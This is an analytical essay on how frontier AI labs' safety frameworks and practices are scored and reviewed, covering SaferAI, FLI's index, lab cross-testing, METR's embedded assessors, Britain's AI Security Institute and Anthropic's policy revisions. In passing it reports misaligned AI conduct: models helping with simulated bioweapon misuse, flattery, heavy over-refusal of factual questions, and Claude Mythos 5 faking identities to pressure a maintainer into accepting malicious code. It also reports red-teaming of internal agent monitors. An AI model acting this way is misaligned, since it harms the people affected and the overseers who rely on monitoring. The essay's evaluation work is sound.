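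One researcher gave the first marks for three dimensions and another for governance. Two more reviewed all the marks for consistency between companies, and the team kept revising until few disagreements remained. SaferAI published its reasons for every mark, writing more than 100,000 words to explain its grading of about a hundred pages of frameworks, so a company can contest a particular judgement. But the reviewers started from a colleague's marks, which may have influenced them. Having two people grade separately and reporting how often they agreed would be a harder test.

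### An invented example

Suppose that a scorer marks three labs on four criteria.

| Criterion | Weight | Lab A | Lab B | Lab C | Highest mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measurable thresholds | 40% | 75 | 25 | 10 | 75 |
| Security of the model's weights | 30% | 50 | 50 | 75 | 75 |
| Rule for halting development | 20% | 25 | 50 | 10 | 50 |
| Outside audit | 10% | 10 | 90 | 25 | 90 |

A lab's score is the sum of its marks, each multiplied by the weight of the criterion:

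- Lab A: (0.4 × 75) + (0.3 × 50) + (0.2 × 25) + (0.1 × 10) = 51
- Lab B: (0.4 × 25) + (0.3 × 50) + (0.2 × 50) + (0.1 × 90) = 44
- Lab C: (0.4 × 10) + (0.3 × 75) + (0.2 × 10) + (0.1 × 25) = 31

The peer ceiling is the score a lab would get if it matched the best lab on every criterion. Here it is (0.4 × 75) + (0.3 × 75) + (0.2 × 50) + (0.1 × 90) = 71.5. Lab C has the lowest overall score but the best security, so stronger labs can still learn from a weaker one. Without Lab C, the ceiling would be only 64.

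Now suppose the scorer decides that outside audits matter more, so raises their weight to 20% and lowers the weight of thresholds to 30%. Lab A falls to 44.5, Lab B rises to 50.5 and Lab C gets 32.5, with a peer ceiling of 73. Lab B now leads, although the frameworks haven't changed.

### What SaferAI found

SaferAI scored the twelve frameworks as they stood in October 2025 and published the study that December. It revised the study in 2026, which moved Anthropic's score from 35% to 34% and the peer ceiling from 52% to 54%. The revised results, in per cent, are:

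| Company | Risk governance | Risk treatment | Risk identification | Risk analysis and evaluation | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49 | 41 | 26 | 21 | 34 |
| OpenAI | 35 | 38 | 32 | 28 | 33 |
| G42 | 38 | 24 | 17 | 18 | 24 |
| Meta | 15 | 20 | 23 | 27 | 21 |
| Google DeepMind | 12 | 27 | 22 | 21 | 20 |
| Microsoft | 25 | 28 | 7 | 13 | 18 |
| Amazon | 21 | 23 | 11 | 16 | 18 |
| xAI | 16 | 5 | 22 | 21 | 16 |
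| NVIDIA | 23 | 14 | 14 | 11 | 16 |
| Magic | 10 | 8 | 12 | 14 | 11 |
| Naver | 18 | 8 | 7 | 7 | 10 |
| Cohere | 7 | 12 | 7 | 5 | 8 |
| Median | 20 | 21 | 16 | 17 | 18 |
| Peer ceiling | 75 | 54 | 47 | 39 | 54 |
| Gap between median and ceiling | 55 | 33 | 31 | 22 | 36 |

The gap is widest in governance. Many of the structures that banks and nuclear operators use appear in at least one framework, but each company has only a few. For example, G42 scored 90% for a management committee on AI risk, while nine companies scored zero. OpenAI and Naver each scored 90% for a board committee that oversees risk, and no other company scored more than 25%.

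The gap is narrowest in risk analysis and evaluation because even the best companies do poorly there. None of them defines its maximum acceptable risk as a combination of probability and severity, or sets a measurable target for its safeguards against misuse, such as the share of attacks that may get through.

Stelling and colleagues suggest that good governance methods exist but few companies use them, while in risk analysis nobody may have good methods yet. This distinction is useful for organising peer review because labs could improve their governance by copying one another, but a meeting about how much risk to accept would have to be more like joint research.

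On 16 of the 65 criteria, the best mark went to a company outside the five leading developers (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta). Amazon, for instance, gave the most detailed account of its security. The leading labs may be able to learn from these companies, or it may be easier for a company to publish an ambitious policy when its models are less dangerous and fewer people check whether it follows the policy. SaferAI helped G42 write its framework, which came third. The study discloses this, and G42's marks may be fair, but a grader with no part in the drafting would have been more convincing.

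The peer ceiling of 54% is a best case because it assumes that one company could adopt the strongest provision on all 65 criteria at once. Stelling and colleagues say they do not know whether practices that work at one company would work at another. Taking the highest of twelve marks on each criterion also favors marks that graders mistakenly set too high, so 54% probably slightly overestimates the best written practice.

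As in the invented example, some rankings depend on the weights. Anthropic leads OpenAI by one point because its governance score is much higher. If governance counted for less than about 19% of the total, with the other dimensions sharing the rest equally, OpenAI would lead. Google DeepMind would overtake Meta if risk treatment counted for a third. Larger differences are more reliable. Anthropic beats G42 in all four dimensions, so reweighting the dimensions could not reverse their order.

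The smaller weights are debatable too. A perfect policy for halting development would earn a company 3.25 points of the total, and a strong "tone from the top" about 0.8. No company promises not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings, and the scoring gives them little reason to, since that promise would earn less than 0.2 points.

At least three of the twelve companies have issued new versions of their frameworks since SaferAI scored them. SaferAI scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, from May 2025. Anthropic issued version 3.0, which it called "a comprehensive rewrite", in February 2026, and version 3.4 took effect in July. Meta published a new Advanced AI Scaling Framework in April 2026, and ten days later Google DeepMind replaced version 3.0 of its framework with version 3.1. At the start of June 2026, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and xAI's policy were still the versions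 SaferAI had scored. The scores for Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind therefore apply to documents that are no longer in force. It is hard to guess how the new versions would score. In its rewrite, for example, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause unilaterally but introduced reports that quantify the risk from its models.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades companies' conduct as well as their frameworks. The Summer 2026 edition covers nine companies and uses 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. The evidence includes tests of the companies' models, reports of people harmed by chatbots, whistleblowing policies, military contracts and positions on legislation. The Institute also sent each company a 35-question survey,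 which five answered.

A panel of seven experts gave the grades: Stuart Russell, David Krueger, Sharon Li, Tegan Maharaj, Yi Zeng, Robert Trager and Sneha Revanur. Most are academics who work on AI safety or governance, and Revanur runs the advocacy group Encode. Panellists graded only the domains that suited their expertise. They used an absolute scale and decided for themselves how much weight to give each indicator. The Institute averaged their grades for each domain, then averaged the six domains to get an overall score on the American scale, where an A is 4.0 and a C is 2.0.

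| Company | SaferAI's score | Institute's grade for safety frameworks | Institute's overall grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | B- | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C | C (2.01) |
| Meta | 21% | C- | D+ (1.32) |
| Z.ai | Not scored | D- | D- (0.88) |
| Alibaba Cloud | Not scored | D- | D- (0.87) |
| xAI | 16% | D | F (0.65) |
| DeepSeek | Not scored | F | F (0.47) |
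| Mistral | Not scored | F | F (0.33) |

The five companies in both exercises rank in the same order, except that Meta and Google DeepMind swap places. Although the panel did its own grading, this agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the Institute took its four indicators for safety frameworks from SaferAI, which also shared its evidence.

Stelling and colleagues attribute the disagreement over Meta to their own focus on explicit commitments. Meta's framework described threat scenarios and monitoring after release in more detail, whereas Google DeepMind's relied on phrases such as "if deemed necessary". The panel also read newer versions of both frameworks. It praised Google DeepMind for matching its security measures to levels defined by the research institute RAND, and criticised Meta for not disclosing some of its thresholds and for giving its board no power over releases.

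Outside the framework domain, Meta falls much further behind. It got an F for existential safety and a D- for current harms, where one reviewer cited a $375 million jury finding over children's safety. xAI got a D for its framework but an F overall, partly because people had used its chatbot Grok to make sexual images of others, including minors. SaferAI would miss all of this because it reads only the frameworks. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud have not published frameworks, but the panel raised their framework grades slightly because they have dedicated safety teams.

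The broader approach gives a fuller picture of a company but makes the grades harder to check. The Institute publishes its evidence and some of the panel's comments but keeps individual grades confidential, so a reader can't tell whether the panellists all gave a C or the C is an average of a B and a D. With SaferAI's study, a reader who disputes a mark can find the sentence in the framework that it was based on.

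### Promises and practice

A company's safety practices may be better or worse than those its framework describes. xAI had committed to sharing its test results, but it released its Grok 4 model without publishing a model card, the usual report on a model's tests. The International AI Safety Report's *Second key update* (2025) found that companies' implementation of their frameworks "can be mixed". Scoring the frameworks alone could therefore rank a careless company with a well-written document above a careful company with a thin one.

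Stelling and colleagues accept this limitation but say they chose practices that companies ought to document publicly. In their view, a low score means that the framework, taken at face value, probably describes inadequate risk management. That is reasonable if outsiders are supposed to rely on the document, but the scores are weak evidence of which company is safer. They also concede that they check whether a commitment is present, not whether it is good. A company could score well for having thresholds that are too high to catch a dangerous model, or for promising an audit and then hiring an incompetent auditor.

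The Institute's wider evidence reduces this problem but does not remove it. The Institute assumes that official company reports are true because it cannot verify them. Companies also rarely disclose how much they spend on protecting their models from theft, so the Institute cannot assess this spending. Only people with access to the labs can check the reports and find out what the companies spend.

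Companies also have a reason to keep their promises vague, because a commitment with a number and a deadline is much easier to break than a statement that the company "may" pause development. California's law on frontier AI adds to the risk of being precise, with fines of up to $1 million each time a company violates its own framework, although it is not yet clear what counts as a violation. SaferAI counters this incentive by giving lower marks for discretionary language. It replies to companies worried about liability that frameworks are supposed to make them accountable. On some criteria it also gives credit for independent audits, which can check what a company does even when its promises are vague.

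In its assessment of Anthropic's rewritten policy, GovAI thinks that, on balance, honesty about constraints is better than commitments a company won't follow in practice. The Institute, by contrast, wants Anthropic to restore its earlier pledge to pause. Both concerns are legitimate, but a single score cannot reflect both because it doesn't distinguish an unrealistic promise from a strict one that the company will keep. Alaga and colleagues handle this better by grading credibility and feasibility separately. A demanding promise can earn a high grade for credibility and a low one for feasibility, so readers can see that the company may have promised too much.

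### Writing to the rubric

Once companies know what earns marks, they can add the right sentences without changing anything else. Some of these gains would take little effort. Anthropic would get about 1.4 more points overall if it described a management risk committee as well as G42 did, which is more than its lead over OpenAI. NVIDIA earned 10% on one of the criteria for finding unknown risks because it said it might test for "emerging risks", while most companies got nothing. SaferAI even gives each company specific suggestions for improving its marks, which a well-meaning company needs and which would also help a company that only wants a higher score.

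Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that public assessment may encourage companies to make strong commitments mainly for their reputation. They publish the details anyway so that others can check the scores and other companies can see practices they could adopt. A commitment written to raise a score may still have some value, because employees can quote it to their managers and, in California, a regulator may be able to enforce it. It is also easier to ask about a committee once a company has mentioned it, even if it exists only on paper.

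Changing the criteria regularly would make them harder to game, but it would also make old and new scores difficult to compare. SaferAI keeps its method fixed so that it can track progress. The Institute's panel is harder to game because it has no fixed weights within a domain and can discount text it does not believe. But a company trying to improve in good faith also can't tell how much a particular change would help.

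### Whether the best is good enough

SaferAI takes its standard from older industries, so labs can't get full marks just by matching one another. (The EU, by contrast, used social indicators that governments could agree on.) A company at the peer ceiling would still miss almost half the available marks. For safeguards against losing control of a model, the median score is 6% and the peer ceiling is 38%.

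But 100% on SaferAI's scale might not be enough either. Stelling and colleagues note that AI may need methods that no industry has yet developed, and that nuclear power accidents have been more contained than the worst AI accidents could be. Alaga and colleagues separate credibility from best practice for this reason. They say the ideal framework might lean towards training no frontier models until someone can formally verify that they are safe. A framework with that policy could not earn credit for it under a rubric based on current practice.

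No one has shown that a higher score means less risk. Stelling and colleagues say that reaching the peer ceiling could make companies substantially safer, but they state this as an assumption. They suggest that researchers interview staff and compare companies' written commitments with their model reports. Until someone does, the peer ceiling measures only how much better the documents could be.

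### Whether scores have changed any framework

The case for public grading is that companies care about their reputation with recruits, investors and regulators, so poor grades should start a "race to the top". There is little sign of one so far. SaferAI's study does not identify any company that changed its framework because of a score. SaferAI re-scored xAI and Google DeepMind after both rewrote their frameworks during the study, and the changes it lists lowered their marks on several criteria. SaferAI also rated companies in October 2024, but those ratings covered all their public documents, so comparing the totals would not show whether the frameworks had improved.

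The Institute's grades have not risen much either. Of the eight companies it graded in both Winter 2025 and Summer 2026, four got a lower overall grade the second time and only Meta got a higher one. The Institute added indicators for safety incidents and military work between the two editions, which may explain part of the decline. Summer 2026 was also the first time since the index began that xAI did not return the survey, which suggests that a company with bad grades may stop cooperating instead of improving.

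Meta is the most plausible success of scoring, since it published a fuller framework in April 2026 and rose from sixth to fourth place. But the Institute links the recent round of new frameworks to approaching legal deadlines in the United States and Europe, and Meta could have had other reasons too. SaferAI's clearest influence is on G42's framework, which it helped write.

SaferAI could test whether its advice helps by publishing advice to each company on a random half of the 65 criteria. If the companies then improved more on those criteria than on the rest, the advice would be the likely reason. Twelve companies would provide 780 marks to compare. The comparison would be imperfect, because companies could still pick up ideas from the advice to their rivals.

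## Who reviews AI labs and what they are allowed to see

Rival labs, industry bodies, external assessors and government institutes can check more of what a lab says about itself than people who only grade its documents can. METR is the best-known external assessor, and Britain's AI Security Institute, founded in 2023, tests frontier models for the government. The table compares the four kinds of reviewer, using the most developed example of each.

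| Reviewer | Expertise | Access | Independence | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival lab | Builds similar models | Released models, with some safeguards relaxed | Competes with the lab it tests | Publishes its own results |
| Industry body | Draws on its members' staff | Whatever members choose to share | Depends on its members | Publishes general reports that do not assess individual members |
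| External assessor | Tests frontier models but does not build them | At most, close to an employee's | Can refuse labs' money but needs their permission to enter | Publishes its conclusions, minus what the lab redacts |
| Government institute | Tests models and knows about national security threats | Unreleased models, if the lab agrees | Answers to ministers | Publishes some results |

Only rival labs are peers in Sabel and Zeitlin's sense. METR can tell a lab that its threshold is badly drawn, but it isn't a peer because it has no threshold of its own to defend.

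### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

In early summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's models. Both published their results that August, Anthropic under the title *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic–OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*. This is probably the closest frontier labs have come to peer review.

Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini for flattery, attempts at self-preservation, willingness to help people who meant harm, and attempts to undermine oversight. It found that o3 behaved as well as Anthropic's own models or better. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were much more willing to help with simulated misuse, including requests about making drugs and biological weapons. All the models from both companies except o3 had some problem with flattery.

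When OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, the models followed a developer's instructions well when a user tried to override them, but jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) worked on them more often than on o3 and o4-mini. On one set of factual questions, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the time. OpenAI's models refused less often but made up more answers.

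The reviewers were less polite than the officials in the EU's meetings, though each company also reported that its rival had done better in some area. The comparison was rough because each lab knew its own models far better than its competitor's. OpenAI said that GPT-5, released that month, had improved on flattery, made-up facts and misuse. But OpenAI was already working on those problems, so the improvement is weak evidence of the review's effect.

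OpenAI and Anthropic do not appear to have repeated their safety tests of each other's models. Repeating them would be fairly easy, since all the models were already on the market and the testers needed little more than a customer's access with some safeguards relaxed. Rivalry is a more likely obstacle than practical difficulty. Shortly before the results came out, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's commercial access to Claude, alleging a breach of its terms, although it said access for safety testing would continue.

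The exercise also covered only part of what an experimentalist review would. The labs tested each other's models but did not review each other's frameworks. OpenAI did not ask Anthropic to justify its threshold for biological weapons, and neither lab saw how the other decides whether a model is safe to release.

### What the Frontier Model Forum shares

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. In March 2025 its members signed an agreement to share safety information. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists three categories:

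- Flaws that could compromise a model, such as jailbreaks or ways of poisoning its training data.
- Threats, such as groups trying to steal or manipulate models and the methods they use.
- Capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, for example in biological weapons, cyberattacks or acting without human control.

Members thus share much the same information as nuclear operators share through INPO, but the Forum's description mentions no reporting deadlines or compulsory recommendations like INPO's. It also omits how many warnings members have exchanged and whether any lab changed a safeguard because of one. The Forum issued a progress update in February 2026 and a brief on incident reporting in May, so the work continues, but its effect on safety is unclear.

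The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* covers good practice in how labs test for dangerous abilities. It offers a "field-wide perspective" and does not describe any one organisation's methods. This probably makes members more willing to contribute, but readers cannot find out which members test badly. The Forum has little reason to tell them, because it depends on its members.

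### When Anthropic has to accept a review

Under version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months that explains what dangers its models pose and why it considers those dangers acceptable. It must get an external review only if the report covers a model that crosses Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research and the public version also leaves out so much that a safety researcher could not judge whether the conclusions are right.

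External review therefore substitutes for public disclosure. Anthropic needs a reviewer only when it redacts a report on a very capable model. It also decides for itself whether these conditions are met, which matters most for models close to the capability threshold, where an outside opinion would be most useful.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust provides a partial check. Its trustees have no financial stake in the company and choose some of the company's directors. Since April 2026 the Trust has been able to request a review of any Risk Report, though the review may be private. Anthropic picks the reviewers after consulting its board, but the Trust must approve them.

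People who review Anthropic must know how tests of dangerous capabilities can give misleading results. Neither they nor their organisation may have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the reviewers may not have close personal relationships with anyone there. Anthropic also wants to avoid teams that depend entirely on continued work for AI companies.

The reviewer receives a nearly complete report within a week of the board and the Trust receiving theirs. Anthropic may withhold only what the law forbids it to share or what it must withhold to protect its legal rights. In the public version, it may also remove trade secrets, private information and details that could help someone cause harm, but it must acknowledge each redaction.

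Anthropic asks for a public review within 30 days. The reviewer assesses the evidence and reasoning, explains any disagreements, recommends ways to reduce risk, and judges whether the redactions are reasonable. Reviewers may criticise Anthropic freely as long as they do not reveal confidential information. But Risk Reports cover models already in use, so a critical review will often come too late to affect a release. Anthropic also plans a separate outside check, about once a year, of whether it has followed the policy's main procedures, but not of whether the resulting decisions were good.

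Anthropic describes external review as an experiment, and METR had already reviewed its Risk Report from February 2026. That report argued that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) found the evidence inadequate. A survey of how staff used the model had too few respondents and overly coarse questions, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion based on the report alone, but it agreed because of other evidence that had appeared since the model's release.

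METR wrote a second version of its review to account for the changes it expected Anthropic to make to the public report. Outside review can evidently get a lab to improve its evidence. However, METR didn't publish its review of the February report until May.

### Assessors inside the labs

METR's access to Anthropic grew considerably during 2026. Before the release of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR had ten business days with the model, scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and one interview, according to METR (2026). METR drafted a summary of its findings, and Anthropic could review and edit the draft before METR approved the final text.

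In October, Anthropic announced that it had given METR staff access similar to that of its own employees. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company wants to be accountable for its decisions but cannot publish everything behind them. Six METR employees work in its offices with company equipment, and Anthropic compares them to bank examiners who work inside the banks they supervise. The company cannot veto their reports (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), but it can require redactions of some sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

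METR staff had been working at Anthropic since 12 August, studying how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at about two and a half full-time people over eleven weeks. METR held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic staff and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI.

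METR's assessors concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, although they would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3 times. Even an assessor who works in a company's offices can examine only what the company agrees to. METR had also planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between safety and capabilities, but Anthropic dropped that check partway through.

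OpenAI announced similar arrangements in November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). It has agreements with METR; Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI models; and Transluce and Goodfire, which develop ways of understanding what happens inside models. Each assessor works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. With four assessors, OpenAI gets a wider range of expertise and depends less on any one judgement. But if each sees only its own part, none may notice a problem that spans several parts. Anthropic's rules carry the same risk, because different reviewers may read different sections of a Risk Report.

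### Britain's plan for best practice

In October 2026, after the prime minister promised to work towards standards for developing the most capable AI systems securely and with appropriate transparency, the AI Security Institute announced that it would help labs develop common technical practices. According to the institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), AI has advanced faster than several of the practices for managing its risks, and some dangers now appear while a model is still in development. The institute wants to work with developers and with bodies such as its American counterpart to establish practices that could later inform formal standards. Daws (2026), in *AI Security Institute outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps*, describes the plan as guidance on gaps in how labs train and evaluate models.

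The EU worked out what "good" water meant in a similar way, except that EU countries had a legal duty to report on their rivers. The institute is not trying to impose requirements on labs, so a lab can ignore the guidance, or help write it and then not follow it.

Besides giving guidance, the institute tests models before release, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities this way. It can also draw on what colleagues at the AI Security Institute know about national security threats, which private assessors may lack. But testing carries risks. During one of the institute's tests, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 created fake identities to pressure a real software maintainer into accepting malicious code, as Bot Mutiny also reports. The institute found no evidence of real-world harm.

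The institute's access to models depends on the goodwill of the American government as well as the labs. In September 2026 the White House asked labs to withhold new models from the institute until American agencies had finished their own reviews. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that access returned after 17 days, but a delay of that length can take up much of the time available for testing before a release. In November, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, listed the lack of legal powers to obtain models and the lack of independent verification of safety claims among the gaps in British law. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* also calls for stronger public institutions to test models before release, but this support does not oblige OpenAI to hand over a model.

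### Candour and publicity

Labs, like nuclear plants, will probably tell a reviewer more if the details stay private, but the public then has to trust the reviewer. For example, in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could publish its main conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and list the kinds of evidence it could not discuss, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of what was holding research back. Readers therefore know what kinds of evidence are missing, but they cannot check the central estimate.

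Even so, the public learned something from this limited publicity. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of the same report, its best estimate was only slightly below two, and it considered a higher figure plausible. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative.

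METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) differs slightly from Anthropic's own assessment. It agrees that catastrophic risk from the models was low but says the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic deserves some credit for letting METR publish this disagreement. A lab with more to hide might not allow it, so a reviewer should at least have a guaranteed right to publish its overall conclusion and to say whether redactions affect it.

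Peer review among labs faces a harder version of this problem because the reviewers would be other AI developers. Anthropic said it made the redactions in METR's assessment to protect information that could help those developers move faster.

### Trade secrets and antitrust law

A lab can share a trade secret with a reviewer without losing legal protection if it takes reasonable steps to keep the information secret, which in practice means confidentiality agreements and tight limits on who sees it. METR's *How We Protect Confidential Information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. This protects the lab but makes it harder for METR's staff to compare what they have seen at different companies.

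Antitrust law, which prevents competitors from working together to restrict competition, should not stop a lab from warning a rival about an attack. In 2014 the American antitrust agencies said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to cause antitrust problems. Discussing future prices, release dates or purchases of computing power would be much riskier, because rivals could use the information to avoid competing.

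An agreement to hold back models until they met a common safety standard would carry even greater antitrust risk, because it would limit what customers could buy. The labs could not count on good intentions as a defense. In 1978 the US Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, rejecting the society's argument that price competition would lead to dangerous work.

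Peer review could avoid most of this risk if reviewers discussed only safety and each lab made its own decisions afterwards. Lawyers could attend the meetings, and a neutral body could remove commercial details from the reports. But labs would need to be more careful about copying INPO's compulsory recommendations, especially if a recommendation delayed a product. OpenAI's proposal to slow development through "collective action among frontier labs" and government measures would raise the problem more directly. Legislators could solve it with a narrow exemption for government-supervised safety agreements.

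### Payment and staff

METR does not accept money from AI companies and cannot take donations from employees of frontier labs. It is funded by other donations and a small income from advising the European AI Office. Labs do give METR large amounts of free model use, which it needs for tests and research. Its independence is unusual and may be hard to extend to a whole industry, because donors would have to pay for reviewers at every lab. If labs paid their own reviewers, each reviewer would have a reason to keep its client happy. Labs could instead pay into a common fund, and a separate body could choose the reviewers.

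Anthropic's evaluators include SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, and Accenture, a consulting firm that also helps its clients adopt Anthropic's models. Accenture may do the work well, but it has a commercial interest in the success of the models it evaluates.

An assessor that takes no money from a lab still depends on the lab for access. Bot Mutiny notes METR's warning that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. The risk of losing access may be a stronger pressure than payment, because METR can find other donors, but only Anthropic can let it review Anthropic. A legal right of access would remove much of that pressure.

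Reviewers and labs also hire from the same small group of people. One member of the METR team at Anthropic had discussed a job there and turned down an offer. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict check that person's work. Anthropic's rules for reviewers cover financial interests and close relationships but do not mention job offers. The rules could require reviewers to report any job approach immediately and ban them from joining a lab for some months after reviewing it. A long ban would have a drawback, since people with recent experience inside a lab often know best where to look for problems.

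### Which reviewers can compare labs

Most of these arrangements examine one lab at a time. Anthropic's external reviews cover its own Risk Reports, and the agreements with OpenAI's embedded assessors cover OpenAI. A reviewer can find serious mistakes this way, but the lab does not have to explain why its practices differ from its competitors'.

METR came closer to a comparison in May 2026. Four companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google) allowed it to run tests on their internal models, see how those models reasoned and look at non-public evidence, according to backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*. METR studied whether AI agents had the means, motive and opportunity to deliberately cause harm inside the companies that built them. Each company received a private report and had a say over the release of non-public evidence. A neutral assessor can apparently examine the same risk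 at four competing companies without requiring them to share confidential evidence with one another.

METR has also tested similar safeguards at two labs. In March 2026, METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking parts of the system that monitors Anthropic's internal AI agents and found several new weaknesses. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, later spent three weeks on the equivalent system at OpenAI and found vulnerabilities there too. The two exercises differed in scope, so counting the weaknesses would not show which lab is safer. But engineers at both labs could learn from the attacks that worked. If METR repeated the same attacks a year later, each lab could also find out whether its fixes had held.

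Comparing developers can also reveal discrepancies that one developer's results would not show. METR's estimate of faster progress at Anthropic rested partly on test scores, which had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Either Anthropic's earlier scores had been too low, or its models were less specialised for the tests than its competitors'.

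The AI Security Institute is well placed to make such comparisons because it tests models from several labs. Other governments' institutes and independent evaluators also use its free testing software, Inspect, which makes it easier to repeat a test elsewhere. The Frontier Model Forum could compare its members' methods too, but it avoids doing so in its field-wide reports. The exercise between OpenAI and Anthropic compared labs directly, but only those two, and only through their released models.

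Anthropic already has a reason to want information about other labs' safeguards. Its policy commits it to make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguard if it has strong evidence that the safeguard is much better and would cost no more to adopt. Anthropic admits it will often lack the information to know when such commitments apply. METR now has people working with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it could tell one lab that the other has a better safeguard if both labs allowed it to.

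## When revising a framework is learning and when it is weakening

Under experimentalist governance, a lab that finds a better safeguard at a competitor is expected to change its framework and must be free to do so. But a lab can use the same freedom to drop a promise that has become burdensome. Outsiders may struggle to tell the two apart, because in both cases the lab publishes a new version and says it has learned from experience.

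### Five tests for a revision

Five tests can help to separate learning from weakening. They are a proposal, not an established standard:

1. The lab states what it has learned, such as a test result or an incident, and why this makes the old rule wrong.
2. A change log lists every change of substance, including removals, so that readers do not have to compare two documents line by line.
3. The lab gives notice, which means that it publishes the change well before the old rule would have held back one of its models.
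4. Outsiders can challenge the change before it takes effect, and the lab has to answer them.
5. If the lab removes a safeguard, it introduces another that protects against the same risk about as well.

These tests apply to changes that loosen a rule. A lab should be able to tighten one immediately. Advance notice is probably the hardest test to fake. A lab can usually find a respectable reason for dropping a rule, and it holds most of the evidence, but it can't pretend that it changed the rule a year before the rule mattered. An honest lab may still fail this test, because people often discover that a rule is badly written only when they first have to apply it.

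### Anthropic's policy up to 2025

Anthropic has the longest public record of revisions. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) includes a log that goes back to the first version.

| Version | In force from | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | First policy |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Arguments replace fixed tests; full testing every six months instead of three |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | New threshold for help to state weapons programmes; two thresholds for AI research |
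| 2.2 | May 2025 | Security standard no longer covers sophisticated insiders |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | Promise to pause removed; Risk Reports and safety goals added |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | Clearer threshold for AI research; Anthropic notes that it may still pause |
| 3.2 | April 2026 | Long-Term Benefit Trust can request outside reviews |
| 3.3 | May 2026 | New threshold for novel weapons |
| 3.4 | July 2026 | Stricter definition of automated AI research; fewer staff see unredacted reports |

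Version 2.0 extended the interval between rounds of tests from three months to six, after Anthropic had finished a round three days late. The change looks convenient, but Anthropic said that the three-month schedule had pushed its teams to test often when they should have been improving the tests, and that the three extra days had produced better results. Both claims are plausible, though outsiders could not check them.

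The same revision replaced a list of fixed tests with a requirement that Anthropic argue that each model was well short of the thresholds. This vaguer rule may be stricter because it put the burden of proof on Anthropic, whereas a model could pass every listed test and still be dangerous in a way the list missed. The weakness is that Anthropic also judged whether the argument was good enough.

Version 2.2 does badly on notice, because Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard just before it would have had to meet the stricter version. The standard had excluded only the most sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state from the threats it covered. In May 2025 Anthropic widened the exclusion to sophisticated insiders in general, and to any insider whom a state had compromised. Eight days later it put the standard into effect for the first time, with the release of Claude Opus 4.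 Anthropic explained that the main danger was large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which was more likely to happen through a jailbreak than through theft, and that only a small number of employees might be able to steal a model anyway. Readers can assess that argument, and it may be right.

### The February 2026 rewrite

Until February 2026, Anthropic described its policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. GovAI explains that this implied a pause if the safeguards were not ready. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) dropped the commitment and separated Anthropic's own plans, which don't depend on what its competitors do, from its recommendations for the whole industry. The protections already in place stayed, but security strong enough to stop a foreign state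 from stealing a model is now only a recommendation to the industry.

Anthropic's main reason was that a lab pausing alone could lose the lead to less careful ones. It also argued that the old policy distorted its judgement by giving it an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a high threshold, since doing so would have triggered very costly safeguards or a pause. According to GovAI, Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, added that the highest level of security in RAND's scheme is not currently possible.

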